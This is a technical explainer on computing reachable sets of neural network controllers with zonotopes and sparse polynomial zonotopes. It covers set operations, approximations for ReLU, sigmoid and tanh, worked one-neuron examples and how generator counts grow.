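# Polynomial and constrained zonotopes for the reachable sets of neural network controllers

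## Why the reachable set of a neural controller is not convex

Reachability analysis is a way of proving that a dynamical system, such as a car or a spacecraft, meets its specification. An analyst fixes a set of starting states and a range of disturbances, and a program computes the reachable set, meaning all the states the system can be in at a given time. If the reachable sets for all times in question contain no unsafe state, no run of the system is unsafe. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) points out that nobody can simulate every scenario, so simulation can find faults but cannot guarantee that none remain.

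When a neural network controls a system, the reachable set tends to bend and fold. Most of the difficulty is in representing this shape on a computer without greatly overestimating its size.

### The network and the loop

A feedforward network computes in layers. Layer i takes the vector yᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it, multiplies it by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ, and applies an activation function μ to each entry of the result:

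yᵢ = μ(Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where y₀ is the input of the network.

Each entry of a layer is one neuron. Three activation functions μ are common in the literature on neural controllers. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is μ(x) = max(0,x). The sigmoid, μ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a similar curve that rises from -1 to 1. The last layer often has no activation function. Every other step in the network is a matrix product or an addition, which keeps a convex set convex, so only μ can make the set non-convex.

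*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) divides neural network verification into two kinds of problem. Open-loop verification checks whether all the outputs of a network on its own have some property, given a set of inputs. In closed-loop verification, the network controls a dynamical system, and the property to check is about the system's states over time. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis from the Technical University of Munich, handles both. CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* gives the examples of a network that must still recognise an image when it is noisy and a network that must keep a safe distance while driving a car.

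The plant is the system being controlled. Its state x changes according to a differential equation ẋ = f(x,u,w), where u is the control input and w is a disturbance. Neural controllers usually run on digital hardware, so Kochdumper and colleagues assume a sampled control loop. At times 0, Δt, 2Δt and so on, the network computes u from the current state, and u stays constant until the next sample while the plant evolves. A verifier repeats these steps with sets instead of points. It computes the inputs that the network can produce from the current set of states, pairs each input with the state that produced it, and propagates the set of pairs forward by Δt.

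*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the report of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, includes a benchmark in which a car follows another car that suddenly brakes. A network of five layers with 20 neurons each sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds for 5 seconds, or 50 control cycles. The distance between the cars must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The lead car may start anywhere between positions 90 and 110 and the follower anywhere between 10 and 11. Their starting speeds also vary within small ranges, and the proof has to cover every combination of these positions and speeds.

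### Enclosures, and why "not proven" is not "unsafe"

The reachable set generally cannot be computed exactly. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every loop with a ReLU controller, whether the loop ever reaches a target set. Their plant takes the control input as its next state, so the network alone computes that state. The network has three inputs and three outputs and carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a very simple model of a computer for which the halting problem is undecidable.

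That result depends on an unlimited number of steps. Over a fixed number of steps and with a linear plant, the reachable set can in principle be computed exactly, because a ReLU network turns a polyhedron into a finite union of polyhedra. But Kochdumper and colleagues note that this union may contain as many as 2ᵛ convex pieces for a network with v neurons. For 50 neurons, that is more than 10¹⁵. For nonlinear plants, there is in general no exact method.

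Verifiers therefore compute an enclosure, or over-approximation, which is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set but may be larger. A method is sound if its enclosures never miss a reachable state. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the standard argument for soundness, an induction over steps. The first enclosure is the initial set. If the enclosure at step k contains every state reachable at step k, then its image under one step of the system contains every state reachable at step k + 1. The method, by construction, returns a set that contains this image.

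A sound enclosure that avoids the unsafe states proves the system safe. If the enclosure overlaps them, the system may be unsafe, or the overlap may contain only states that no run visits. Xie and Alanwar's method therefore returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN, and they stress that UNKNOWN carries no information.

To show that a system is unsafe, a verifier needs an actual run that breaks the specification. For this reason, the network verifier in the CORA toolbox has three possible answers: true, false with a counterexample, and an empty result (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, *Manual*). For closed loops in the 2026 competition, CORA first simulated random runs. When one of them broke the specification, CORA recomputed that run with reachability analysis, because a simulation is not sound. It refuted the specification of an airplane benchmark this way, but reached no verdict on a spacecraft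 docking benchmark. The simulated docking runs look stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the computed set "explodes over time".

### Zonotopes and the operations they make cheap

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex and a crescent is not. The convex sets at the root of most of the methods in this field are zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators, and consists of the points

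c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ, with every factor βᵢ anywhere in [-1,1].

In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. Describing a zonotope by its centre and generators is compact. The competition's quadrotor benchmark has 12 state variables, and a box in 12 dimensions has 4,096 corners, but its centre and generators take only 156 numbers.

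Reachability analysis relies mainly on linear maps and Minkowski sums, and zonotopes support both exactly. To multiply every point of a zonotope by a matrix M, one multiplies the centre and each generator by M and leaves the factors unchanged. The Minkowski sum adds every point of one set to every point of another. For two zonotopes, one adds the centres and combines the two lists of generators. With n generators in n dimensions, Althoff and colleagues estimate that a map into m dimensions takes on the order of mn² operations and the sum takes on the order of n.

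For a linear plant with bounded disturbances and no network, a linear map and a Minkowski sum are nearly enough to compute the reachable set. The linear map moves the set forward in time, and the Minkowski sum adds the effect of the disturbance. The reachable set at each instant stays convex if the initial set and the disturbance set are convex. But the image of a zonotope under a quadratic map is generally not a zonotope, and neither is the union or intersection of two zonotopes.

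### A controller with one neuron

A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Let the state x lie in [-1,1], let the controller be a single ReLU neuron, u = max(0,x), and let the next state be x - u. If x is negative, u is 0 and the state doesn't change. If x is positive, u equals x and the next state is 0. The true set of next states is therefore [-1,0].

The pairs (x,u) form a bent line that runs along the horizontal axis from (-1,0) to (0,0) and then climbs to (1,1). A method that ignores how u depends on x keeps only the two ranges, x in [-1,1] and u in [0,1], and has to allow every combination of them. It therefore computes the range of x - u as [-2,1], which is three times as wide as the true range. The lower bound comes from x = -1 and u = 1, and the upper bound from x = 1 and u = 0, but the controller never produces either pair.

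For this loop, the methods differ in how tightly they bound x - u and in whether they can rule out u = 0.4 at x = 0, where the controller outputs 0.

To answer the first question, a method must account for u being large only when x is large. A convex enclosure can do this, because a linear expression like x - u has the same smallest and largest values on a set as on the smallest convex set around it. The answer to the second question depends on the bend in the line. Any convex set that contains the line contains its end points, (-1,0) and (1,1), and therefore their midpoint, (0,0.5). It also contains the corner, (0,0), and therefore every point between the corner and the midpoint, including (0,0.4), so no single convex enclosure can exclude that point, however much computation is used.

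The set of next states in this example is an interval, and therefore convex, only because the plant has one state variable. If we add a second state variable that records the last control input and leave the first unchanged, the reachable set is the bent line itself. If (0, 0.4) is an unsafe state, the system is safe, but no single convex enclosure can prove it because any convex set containing the line also contains that point.

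### Where the bending comes from, and how excess grows

Activation functions are one source of non-convexity. A ReLU adds a corner to the set, and a network with many ReLU neurons adds many corners at different angles. Kochdumper and colleagues give this as the reason convex enclosures of a network's outputs are often too loose for verification. Sigmoid and tanh neurons bend the set smoothly, which is no easier to represent. Xie and Alanwar prove that no finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities exactly describes the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, so even a set built from polynomials can only enclose it.

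The plant is the other source of nonconvexity, even without a neural network. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car, the position changes at rates v cos θ and v sin θ along the two axes, where v is the speed and θ the heading. Suppose a car starts from a known point and moves at a constant speed of 1, with a fixed heading known only to within some range. After t seconds, its possible positions form an arc of a circle with radius t. The midpoint between the ends of the arc lies inside the circle, where the car cannot be at that moment, so the set of possible positions is not convex.

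In a closed loop, the network and a nonlinear plant alternately bend the reachable set. If the plant is linear, only the network bends it. The docking benchmark on which CORA's sets explode has linear dynamics, so all the nonlinearity in that loop comes from the network, which has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons.

Excess also accumulates across control steps, because each step starts from the previous enclosure instead of the true set. In the small example, the true state lies in [-1,0] after one step, where the controller outputs 0 and the state stops moving. The method that ignores the dependence goes from [-2,1] to [-3,1] to [-4,1], and reaches [-1-k,1] after k steps. If states at or below -5 are unsafe, this method fails to verify safety at the fourth step, although the true state never goes below -1. Making only the later steps exact would not remove all the excess. A method that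 is loose in the first step and exact afterwards obtains [-2,0] and keeps it, because this loop leaves negative states unchanged. The excess can shrink again in loops that pull states together.

Xie and Alanwar's method, like most, replaces a nonlinear function with a polynomial and an error bound that must hold over the whole current enclosure. A wider enclosure means a larger error bound, which widens the next enclosure. ReLU networks behave similarly. A neuron whose inputs all lie on one side of zero is linear and needs no approximation, but a wider enclosure pushes more neurons across zero, and each of these must be approximated. Simplifying the sets to save memory enlarges them further at every step. Althoff and colleagues warn that smaller time steps then generally no longer improve accuracy, which is known as the wrapping effect.

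A verifier can store the set in three ways. It can keep one curved set using polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of factors. It can use convex sets trimmed by linear constraints, such as constrained zonotopes and star sets, and accept that (0,0.4) stays in the set. Or it can use many small sets. The controller is linear on each side of zero, so cutting the interval [-1,1] there gives exact answers to both questions with plain zonotopes, but a network with many neurons may need very many cuts. In practice, verifiers combine these methods. CORA relies on polynomial zonotopes, but in the 2026 competition it could verify the conventionally trained controller of a navigating robot only by splitting the set repeatedly.

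## Polynomial zonotopes: one curved set described by polynomials

In an ordinary zonotope, each generator is multiplied by its own factor, so every point depends linearly on the factors and the set is always convex. In a polynomial zonotope, a generator may instead be multiplied by a product such as α₁³α₂, whose factors also multiply other generators. A single set can therefore be curved, like the reachable set of a neural controller.

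In the form that Kochdumper and colleagues use for neural networks, a polynomial zonotope consists of the points

c + m₁g₁ + … + mₕgₕ + β₁r₁ + … + βₛrₛ, where mᵢ = α₁^E(1,i) · α₂^E(2,i) · … · αₚ^E(p,i),

and every factor αₖ and βⱼ can lie anywhere in [-1,1]. The vector c is the centre. The vectors g₁, …, gₕ are the dependent generators, and the α's in front of them are the dependent factors, which several generators can share. The exponent matrix E has one row for each dependent factor and one column for each dependent generator. Its entries are whole numbers from 0 upwards, and E(k,i) is the power of αₖ in front of gᵢ. The vectors r₁, …, rₛ are the independent generators, each with a factor β that appears nowhere else. If every mᵢ is a single factor that no other generator uses, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

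### An example, term by term

Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, give this two-dimensional example:

(4,4) + α₁(2,0) + α₂(1,2) + α₁³α₂(2,2) + β₁(1,0).

Its exponent matrix has the columns (1,0), (0,1) and (3,1), one for each of the three dependent generators.

The centre and the first generator give a horizontal segment from (2,4) to (6,4). The second generator sweeps this segment along (1,2) to form a parallelogram with corners (1,2), (5,2), (7,6) and (3,6). So far, the set is a zonotope.

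The third generator adds no new factor. A point's position in the parallelogram already determines α₁ and α₂, so the term α₁³α₂(2,2) moves each point by a known amount. Points move up and to the right if α₁ and α₂ have the same sign, and down and to the left if they have opposite signs. The corner (7,6) goes to (9,8), (1,2) to (3,4), (5,2) to (3,0) and (3,6) to (1,4). Because α₁ is cubed, points with α₁ near zero hardly move, so two of the four edges become curves. The independent generator then stretches every point into a horizontal segment that extends one unit to the left and right.

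The set is not convex, because it contains the points (0,4) and (2,0) but not their midpoint, (1,2). The first point comes from α₁ = -1, α₂ = 1 and β₁ = -1, and the second from α₁ = 1, α₂ = -1 and β₁ = -1. A point whose second coordinate is 2 needs α₂(1 + α₁³) = -1, which is possible only if α₁ is at least 0, and the first coordinate is then at least 2. An ordinary zonotope with the same centre and the same four vectors does contain the point (1,2), because it can set the factors of the vectors (2,0) and (1,2) to -1 and the other two factors to 0.

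### From every product to the products in use

Althoff (2013) introduced polynomial zonotopes in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets*. Earlier methods linearised the nonlinear plant at each time step and treated the linearisation error as an extra disturbance. The error grew with the set, so the program had to split large sets and continue with the pieces in parallel. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables that contribute to the error. Althoff instead kept the quadratic terms of the plant's Taylor expansion. A quadratic map can turn a convex set into a nonconvex one, and enclosing each result in a convex set would have lost most of the added accuracy, so the method needed a nonconvex representation.

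Althoff's first test was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two variables. With 230 dependent and 100 independent generators, the program followed a complete cycle without splitting in 23 seconds. Ordinary zonotopes with the same total number of generators grew without bound unless the program split them. The second test was a model of cell ageing with nine variables:

| Method | Sets in parallel at the end | Time (seconds) |
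|---|---|---|
| Quadratic terms, polynomial zonotopes | 1 | 1,180 |
| Quadratic terms, ordinary zonotopes | 6 | 4,121 |
| Linearisation, ordinary zonotopes | 98 | 18,316 |

Neither system contains a neural network, and these are the inventor's own examples, but they isolate the effect of the representation because the first two rows use the same approximation of the plant and the same number of generators. Conditions were also fairly favourable for the linearisation method here, since one variable caused most of the error and the program could split mainly in one direction.

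The 2013 definition has a slot for every product of up to η factors, whether or not the set needs it. With p factors, the number of slots grows like p to the power η. For 20 factors and η = 2, as in the oscillator test, there are 230. For 20 factors and η = 10, Kochdumper and Althoff count 30,045,015, even if the set is one-dimensional and uses only one product. Their count is too low for the example they print, α₁ · … · α₁₉ · α₂₀¹⁰, which has a total degree of 29 and would need about 28 trillion slots in the older form. In their sparse form, the exponent matrix lists only the products that occur, so a one-dimensional set with a single product needs one generator. The sparse form also removes the need to choose a maximum degree in advance. In papers on neural network verification, "polynomial zonotope" usually means this form.

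### Identifiers and exact addition

In the one-neuron loop, the next state is x - u, and most of the excess in the crude enclosure came from ignoring that u depends on x. Polynomial zonotopes record such dependencies by giving each dependent factor an integer identifier. Two sets that contain the same identifier share that factor, so choosing its value in one set also fixes it in the other.

Suppose the controller were linear, with u = x/2. The state is x = α₁ and the control input is α₁/2, which keeps the same factor identifier. Their difference is α₁ - α₁/2 = α₁/2, which has the correct range, [-0.5,0.5]. If the program gave the control input a new factor, it would compute α₁ - α₂/2 and obtain the range [-1.5,1.5].

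Kochdumper and Althoff build the first kind of sum in three steps. The mergeID operation lines up the two exponent matrices by adding a row of zeros for each factor that one of the sets lacks, which leaves both sets unchanged. Exact addition then adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators, keeping the exponents. The joined list may contain several generators with the same column of exponents, such as the 1 and the -1/2 that both multiply α₁ above. The compact operation finds them by sorting the columns and replaces them with their sum, again without changing the set.

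The Minkowski sum also joins the lists, but it gives every factor a new identifier and so drops any dependence between the two sets. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference by adding the square α₁(1,0) + α₂(0,1) to its image under the matrix that sends (1,0) to (1,1) and (0,1) to (-1,1). Exact addition gives α₁(2,1) + α₂(-1,2), a square with an area of 20. The Minkowski sum has four generators with separate factors and an area of 28. If only α₂ gets a new identifier in one of the sets, the area is 24.

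All of this works for sets that are not curved. *Reachability Analysis of ARMAX Models* (2023) labels the factors of ordinary zonotopes for the same purpose, and notes that exact addition and the Minkowski sum give the same result when two sets share no labels.

Shared identifiers make sets smaller, so sharing one between independent quantities makes a proof unsound. For example, the disturbances at two consecutive time steps can both range over [-1,1] but take different values. If a program gave them the same identifier, it would compute their difference as 0, when it can be anything in [-2,2]. Huang and colleagues therefore have an operation that replaces identifiers with new ones wherever a dependence does not hold.

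Keeping the identifiers through a whole computation also keeps the factors of the initial set in the final set. Fixing these factors or narrowing their ranges picks out the states reachable from a smaller initial set. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) uses this to enclose such subsets almost instantly, whereas earlier methods had to repeat the whole reachability analysis. One application is the search for unsafe runs.

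### Why polynomial maps stay inside the class

The main argument for using polynomial zonotopes on neural networks is that a polynomial map turns one polynomial zonotope into another, with no approximation. This holds because each coordinate of a point in the set is a polynomial in the factors. Substituting these polynomials into another polynomial and expanding gives a polynomial in the same factors, and its coefficients are the new generators.

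A linear map works as it does for an ordinary zonotope and leaves the exponents unchanged. A quadratic map multiplies terms in pairs. Multiplying two products of factors adds their exponents, so α₁ times α₁³α₂ is α₁⁴α₂, and the column (1,0) plus (3,1) is (4,1). The dependent part of the example above has four terms, counting the centre, so a quadratic map produces 16 products, which the compact operation reduces to 10. Repeating the multiplication gives higher powers. Althoff proved in 2013 that the quadratic image of an ordinary zonotope is exactly a polynomial zonotope.

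A result from Xie and Alanwar confirms in practice that polynomial zonotopes are closed under polynomial maps. They compared two ways of approximating nonlinear functions by polynomials. On two oscillators whose dynamics were already polynomial, there was nothing to approximate, and the two methods produced bit-for-bit identical enclosures across 280 paired runs.

The class is also closed under Minkowski sums, Cartesian products and convex hulls, as Kochdumper (2022), in *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, shows. The convex hull is less obvious than the others. The segment between two points v and w consists of the points ½(1 + λ)v + ½(1 - λ)w with λ in [-1,1], so a new factor λ is enough to describe it. Repeating this for each corner turns any bounded convex polytope into a polynomial zonotope. The triangle with corners (0,0),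 (1,0) and (0,1), for example, is

(¼,¼) + λ(¼,-¼) + μ(¼,¼) + λμ(¼,-¼).

An ordinary zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot be a triangle. The intersection or union of two polynomial zonotopes is not always a polynomial zonotope, so Kochdumper adds constraints on the factors to represent these sets.

Kochdumper and Althoff compare the cost of four operations with that of quadratic zonotopes, which are polynomial zonotopes of degree two with a slot for every product. Here n is the dimension of the set and m the dimension of the result:

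| Operation | Sparse polynomial zonotope | Quadratic zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a matrix | O(n²m) | O(n²m) |
| Minkowski sum with a zonotope | O(1) | O(n) |
| Enclosure by a zonotope | O(n²) | O(n²) |
| Quadratic map | O(n³ log n + n³m) | O(n⁴m) |

The last row follows their proofs, which give n³ log n. Their printed table has n log n, which looks like a slip. For a map from n dimensions to n dimensions, the sparse form still saves a factor of n.

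These bounds assume that the numbers of generators and factors grow only in proportion to n. A quadratic map roughly squares the number of generators, so the bounds hold over many steps only if the program keeps simplifying the set. Kochdumper and Althoff's method for enclosing a polynomial zonotope in a polytope has a much larger bound of O(2^(n²)).

### Why keep independent generators

Independent generators are unnecessary in principle, because a program can rename each β as a new α, add a row for it to the exponent matrix, and represent the same set with only dependent generators. Kochdumper and Althoff keep independent generators because they require little computation. Linear maps and Minkowski sums handle them exactly, while more complicated operations approximate them quickly.

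When the program computes a quadratic map, it represents products that contain only α's exactly. It replaces each product that contains a β with a new factor in [-1,1], which encloses these products in an ordinary zonotope whose generators become the independent generators of the result. If all the exponents in such a product are even, the product can't be negative, so the program uses the range [0,1] instead. It does this by adding half of the generator to the centre and keeping the other half as the generator.

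A one-dimensional case shows what this costs. Let z = α₁ + 0.1β₁, so that z lies in [-1.1,1.1] and z² in [0,1.21]. Multiplying out gives

z² = α₁² + 0.2α₁β₁ + 0.01β₁².

The program keeps α₁², replaces α₁β₁ with a new factor and β₁² with a number in [0,1], and obtains the enclosure [-0.2,1.21]. The upper end is exact, but the lower end is too low, since a square cannot be negative. This happens because the new factor varies independently of the α₁ in the first term. If β₁ had been a dependent factor, the result would have been exact, with three dependent generators instead of one.

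The damage is small as long as the independent generators are short, but they accumulate over many steps, partly because order reduction turns the smallest dependent generators into independent ones.

### What no polynomial zonotope can represent

A verifier can pass polynomial zonotopes through a polynomial without any error, but it cannot do this for ReLU networks in general. The graph of a single ReLU on [-1,1], the bent line from (-1,0) through (0,0) to (1,1), is not a polynomial zonotope, whatever the degree and the number of factors.

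To see why, suppose that a polynomial zonotope were exactly this line. Its two coordinates would be polynomials P and Q in the factors, with Q = max(0,P) everywhere in the box of allowed factor values. Since (-1,0) is on the line, P equals -1 for some choice of factors. P is continuous, so it stays negative on an open part of the box around that choice, where Q must be 0. A polynomial that is 0 on an open region is 0 everywhere, so Q would be 0 on the whole box and the set could not contain (1,1).

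A theorem from real algebraic geometry, where these sets have another name, leads to the same conclusion. *On the one dimensional polynomial, regular and regulous images of closed balls* (Fernando, 2024) characterises the one-dimensional sets that are images of a ball under a polynomial map. These sets must be irreducible, and the ReLU graph is not, because it consists of pieces of two different lines. The theorem is about balls, but it also applies to polynomial zonotopes, whose factors fill a box, because polynomials can map a ball onto a box of the same dimension and a box onto a ball (Fernando and Ueno, 2024, *On polynomial images of a closed ball*).

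Polynomial zonotopes also cannot represent some smooth curves exactly. In the unicycle example, the possible positions of a car with an uncertain heading form a circular arc of radius t. If polynomials P and Q gave the coordinates of the points on this arc, P² + Q² would equal t² on the box of factors, and therefore everywhere. Both polynomials would then be bounded on the whole space, which is possible only for constants, so the set would be a single point. Fernando and Ueno use nearly the same argument to show that no polynomial map takes a ball onto a sphere.

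Xie and Alanwar give a different argument that the graph of the sigmoid σ over an interval is not a polynomial zonotope. A polynomial zonotope is the image of a box under a polynomial map. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, any such image is semialgebraic, meaning that a finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities can describe it. If the graph of σ were semialgebraic, then e⁻ˣ = (1 - σ)/σ would be an algebraic function of x, and it isn't. The argument also applies to the hyperbolic tangent, which is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, but not to ReLU, whose graph is semialgebraic. Xie and Alanwar also note that applying a quotient of polynomials to a polynomial zonotope can produce a set that is not a polynomial zonotope, so terms such as 1/(1 + x²) in a plant model need an approximation too.

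Fernando and Ueno's main theorem suggests that this limit is mild in principle. They prove that a finite union of full-dimensional convex polytopes is a polynomial image of a ball exactly when an analytic path (one given locally by a power series) can join any two of its points without leaving the union. Thickening the ReLU graph by 0.1 upwards and downwards gives two parallelograms that share an edge. An analytic path can round the bend inside this strip, so the strip is a polynomial zonotope. It excludes the point (0,0.4), which every convex enclosure of the graph must contain. A strip of any other positive width is also a polynomial zonotope.

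With a fixed number of factors, the degree must grow without limit as the strip narrows, because otherwise the strips would converge to a polynomial zonotope that equals the graph. Fernando and Ueno leave open what the lowest degree is for a given union of polytopes.

In practice, verifiers use a low-degree polynomial with an error interval. For each neuron that the polynomial does not match exactly, the error adds an independent generator to the layer's output, and the quadratic maps in later layers handle that generator only approximately.

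## Passing a polynomial zonotope through a neural network

Kochdumper and colleagues pass a polynomial zonotope through a network layer by layer. They replace each activation function with a quadratic polynomial, apply the polynomial to the set, and enlarge the result to cover the approximation error. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA still used this algorithm in the 2026 competition, together with a later extension that raises the degree of the polynomials automatically. CORA imports networks in several formats, including the common ONNX format.

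### The algorithm for one layer

A layer receives a polynomial zonotope with one coordinate for each neuron of the layer before. For each of its own neurons, the program does the following:

1. It multiplies the set by the neuron's row of weights and adds the bias. This gives a one-dimensional polynomial zonotope that contains every value the neuron can receive.
2. It computes an interval [l,u] that contains this one-dimensional set.
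3. It chooses a quadratic g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ that is close to the activation function μ on [l,u].
4. It applies g to the one-dimensional set with the quadratic map.
5. It bounds the difference μ(x) - g(x) over [l,u] by an error interval.

The program then stacks the one-dimensional results into a set for the whole layer and adds the error intervals. For each interval, it shifts the centre by the midpoint and adds an independent generator whose length is half the interval's width. The enclosure is sound because, for every x the neuron can receive, μ(x) equals g(x) plus an error that lies in the interval.

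All neurons in a layer start from the same dependent factors and exponents, and the quadratic map produces the same new exponents for each neuron. The whole layer therefore shares one exponent matrix, and the output set captures how the neurons vary together. The errors get separate factors, so the output set does not capture how each error depends on its neuron's input.

In step 2, the program bounds each term separately and adds the bounds, because computing the exact range for every neuron would be far too slow. A dependent generator g contributes anything between -g and g, or between 0 and g if all its exponents are even. The summed bounds can be loose. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) gives the example α₁ - α₁α₂², which ranges over [-1,1] but gets the bound [-2,2]. An overly wide interval keeps the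 enclosure sound but increases the error of the quadratic.

### Polynomials for ReLU

Only ReLU neurons whose input interval extends to both sides of zero need an approximation. For these, Kochdumper and colleagues give a closed form. They require that g and its slope are both 0 at l and that g equals u at u, which leaves only one quadratic:

g(x) = u · ((x - l)/(u - l))².

The program bounds the error of any quadratic g exactly by splitting [l,u] at zero. ReLU is linear on each piece, so the error μ - g is quadratic there, and its largest and smallest values occur either at the ends of the piece or where its derivative is zero. For the closed-form quadratic, the lowest error is -ul²/(u - l)², at x = 0. The highest error is 0 if u ≤ |l|, and (u + l)²/(4u) otherwise.

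The main alternative is a linear relaxation, the standard way of passing ordinary zonotopes through a network. It encloses the ReLU graph in a band around a line of slope u/(u - l), with a total height of -ul/(u - l). *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) builds on such zonotope enclosures and describes them as a good compromise between efficiency and expressivity. Star sets can use a tighter linear relaxation, a triangle, because they allow inequality constraints.

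If l = -u, the closed-form quadratic has an error interval half as wide as the linear band. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on the symmetry. With l = -1 and u = 9, the quadratic's error interval is about 1.87 wide, while the linear band is 0.9 wide. By this measure, the line is better once u exceeds about 4.5 times |l|. When |l| is much larger than u, the two widths are nearly equal.

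The third option is polynomial regression, which works for any activation function. The program fits a quadratic by least squares to the function's values at ten evenly spaced points in [l,u]. It can also try several methods for each neuron and keep the one with the narrowest error interval.

### Polynomials for sigmoid and tanh

For the smooth activation functions, Kochdumper and colleagues compare regression with a second-order Taylor expansion at the midpoint of [l,u]. The expansion is most accurate near the midpoint and can be inaccurate at the ends, while regression spreads the error over the interval. In their experiments, regression usually gave the tighter enclosure.

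Kochdumper and colleagues also use a linear relaxation here, adopted from earlier zonotope methods. Its slope is the smaller of μ's slopes at l and u. Since μ is at least this steep everywhere in between, the difference between μ and the line never decreases from l to u, so the extreme errors are at the two ends. The signs in their formulas for the two error bounds are swapped, both here and for ReLU. *From Points to Sets* (2026) instead uses the slope of the chord joining the curve's points at l and u, and computes the error interval analytically.

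The choice matters a good deal even for a single neuron. For tanh on [-1,1], the four methods give these results:

| Method | Polynomial | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller end slope | 0.42x | ±0.34 |
| Taylor expansion at 0 | x | ±0.24 |
| Chord slope | 0.76x | ±0.08 |
| Regression | 0.82x | ±0.06 |

None of the polynomials has a quadratic term, because tanh is an odd function and the interval is symmetric. A quadratic therefore fits tanh no better than a well-chosen line on this interval, though it does improve the fit on intervals where the curve bends mostly one way.

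To bound the error of approximating the sigmoid or tanh function μ by a quadratic g, the program samples μ - g on a grid. The slope of μ lies between 0 and 0.25 for the sigmoid and between 0 and 1 for tanh, and the slope of g lies between its slopes at l and u. These bounds limit how much μ - g can change from one sample to the next. The program makes the grid fine enough that this change is at most δ, then adds δ to the largest sample and subtracts it from the smallest. Kochdumper and colleagues use δ = 0.001, which takes about 1,640 samples for the regression line in the table.

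### The one-neuron controller again

In the small example, the state x lies in [-1,1], the controller is u = max(0,x), and the next state is x - u. The input interval is symmetric, which suits the closed form. It gives

g(x) = 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25,

with an error in [-0.25,0]. The quadratic touches the ReLU at x = -1 and x = 1 and lies above it in between, by at most 0.25 at the corner. Writing the state as α₁ and the error as -0.125 + 0.125β₁, the control input is

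0.25α₁² + 0.5α₁ + 0.125 + 0.125β₁.

The linear relaxation gives 0.5x + 0.25 with an error of ±0.25. Regression gives roughly 0.43x² + 0.5x + 0.10, with an error between -0.10 and 0.04. The sets they produce answer the two questions about this loop as follows:

| Enclosure | Control inputs allowed at x = 0 | Range of x - u |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for x and u | [0,1] | [-2,1] |
| Linear relaxation | [0,0.5] | [-1,0.5] |
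| Quadratic, closed form | [0,0.25] | [-1,0.25] |
| Quadratic, regression | [0,0.15] | [-1.07,0.15] |
| True set | 0 only | [-1,0] |

The linear relaxation has no curvature, but it removes three quarters of the excess range because it keeps the dependence of u on x. Only the two quadratics rule out u = 0.4 at x = 0. Regression has the narrower error interval here but slightly overshoots the lower end of x - u, which the closed form gives exactly. Kochdumper and colleagues found that the closed form usually gives the tighter image for ReLU networks, so a narrow error interval at one neuron does not reliably indicate a tight image for the whole network.

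The quick bound of step 2 loses some of this gain. With the closed form, the next state is

0.5α₁ - 0.25α₁² - 0.125 - 0.125β₁.

If the program bounds each term separately, it can use α₁ = 1 in the first term and α₁ = 0 in the second, which gives [-1,0.5] instead of [-1,0.25]. This interval is no better than the one from the linear relaxation. The set itself is still smaller than the linear relaxation's, but if it were the input to another neuron, that neuron's polynomial would be fitted to the wider interval.

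### How fast the set grows

A quadratic map keeps the h existing dependent generators and adds one for each square and each pairwise product, for a total of h(h + 3)/2. A network with two inputs starts with two dependent generators, and three quadratic layers increase this to 5, then 20, then 230. With only two factors, many of these generators have the same exponents, and merging them after each layer leaves 5, 14 and 44.

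Merging helps less when the network has many inputs. A 28 by 28 pixel image, with a separate uncertainty for each pixel, needs 784 dependent generators. A single quadratic layer turns these into 308,504 generators, and no two of them have the same exponents.

The independent generators multiply as well. From q of them, the quadratic map makes

q(q + 2h + 3)/2,

because it keeps the original q, adds one for each product of an independent with a dependent generator, and adds one for each square and pair of independent generators. Each neuron that needs an approximation then contributes one more for its error. Suppose the network with two inputs has 50 such neurons in every layer. Even with merging, the number of independent generators is 50 after the first layer, 1,625 after the second and 1,345,550 after the third. In a deep network, most of the set's description soon consists of products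 of approximation errors.

Kochdumper and colleagues suggest reducing the order after each layer or using linear approximations in some layers. A linear approximation adds only the error generators. For aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers, they used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the rest. They fitted the quadratics by regression, although the networks use ReLU. They left automatic selection of the quadratic layers to future work.

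### Raising the degree where it matters

Ladner and Althoff took up this problem and also allowed degrees above two. Their program starts with a line for every neuron and computes the output set. If the set avoids the unsafe outputs, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program raises the degree for some neurons and computes the set again, without ever splitting it, until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

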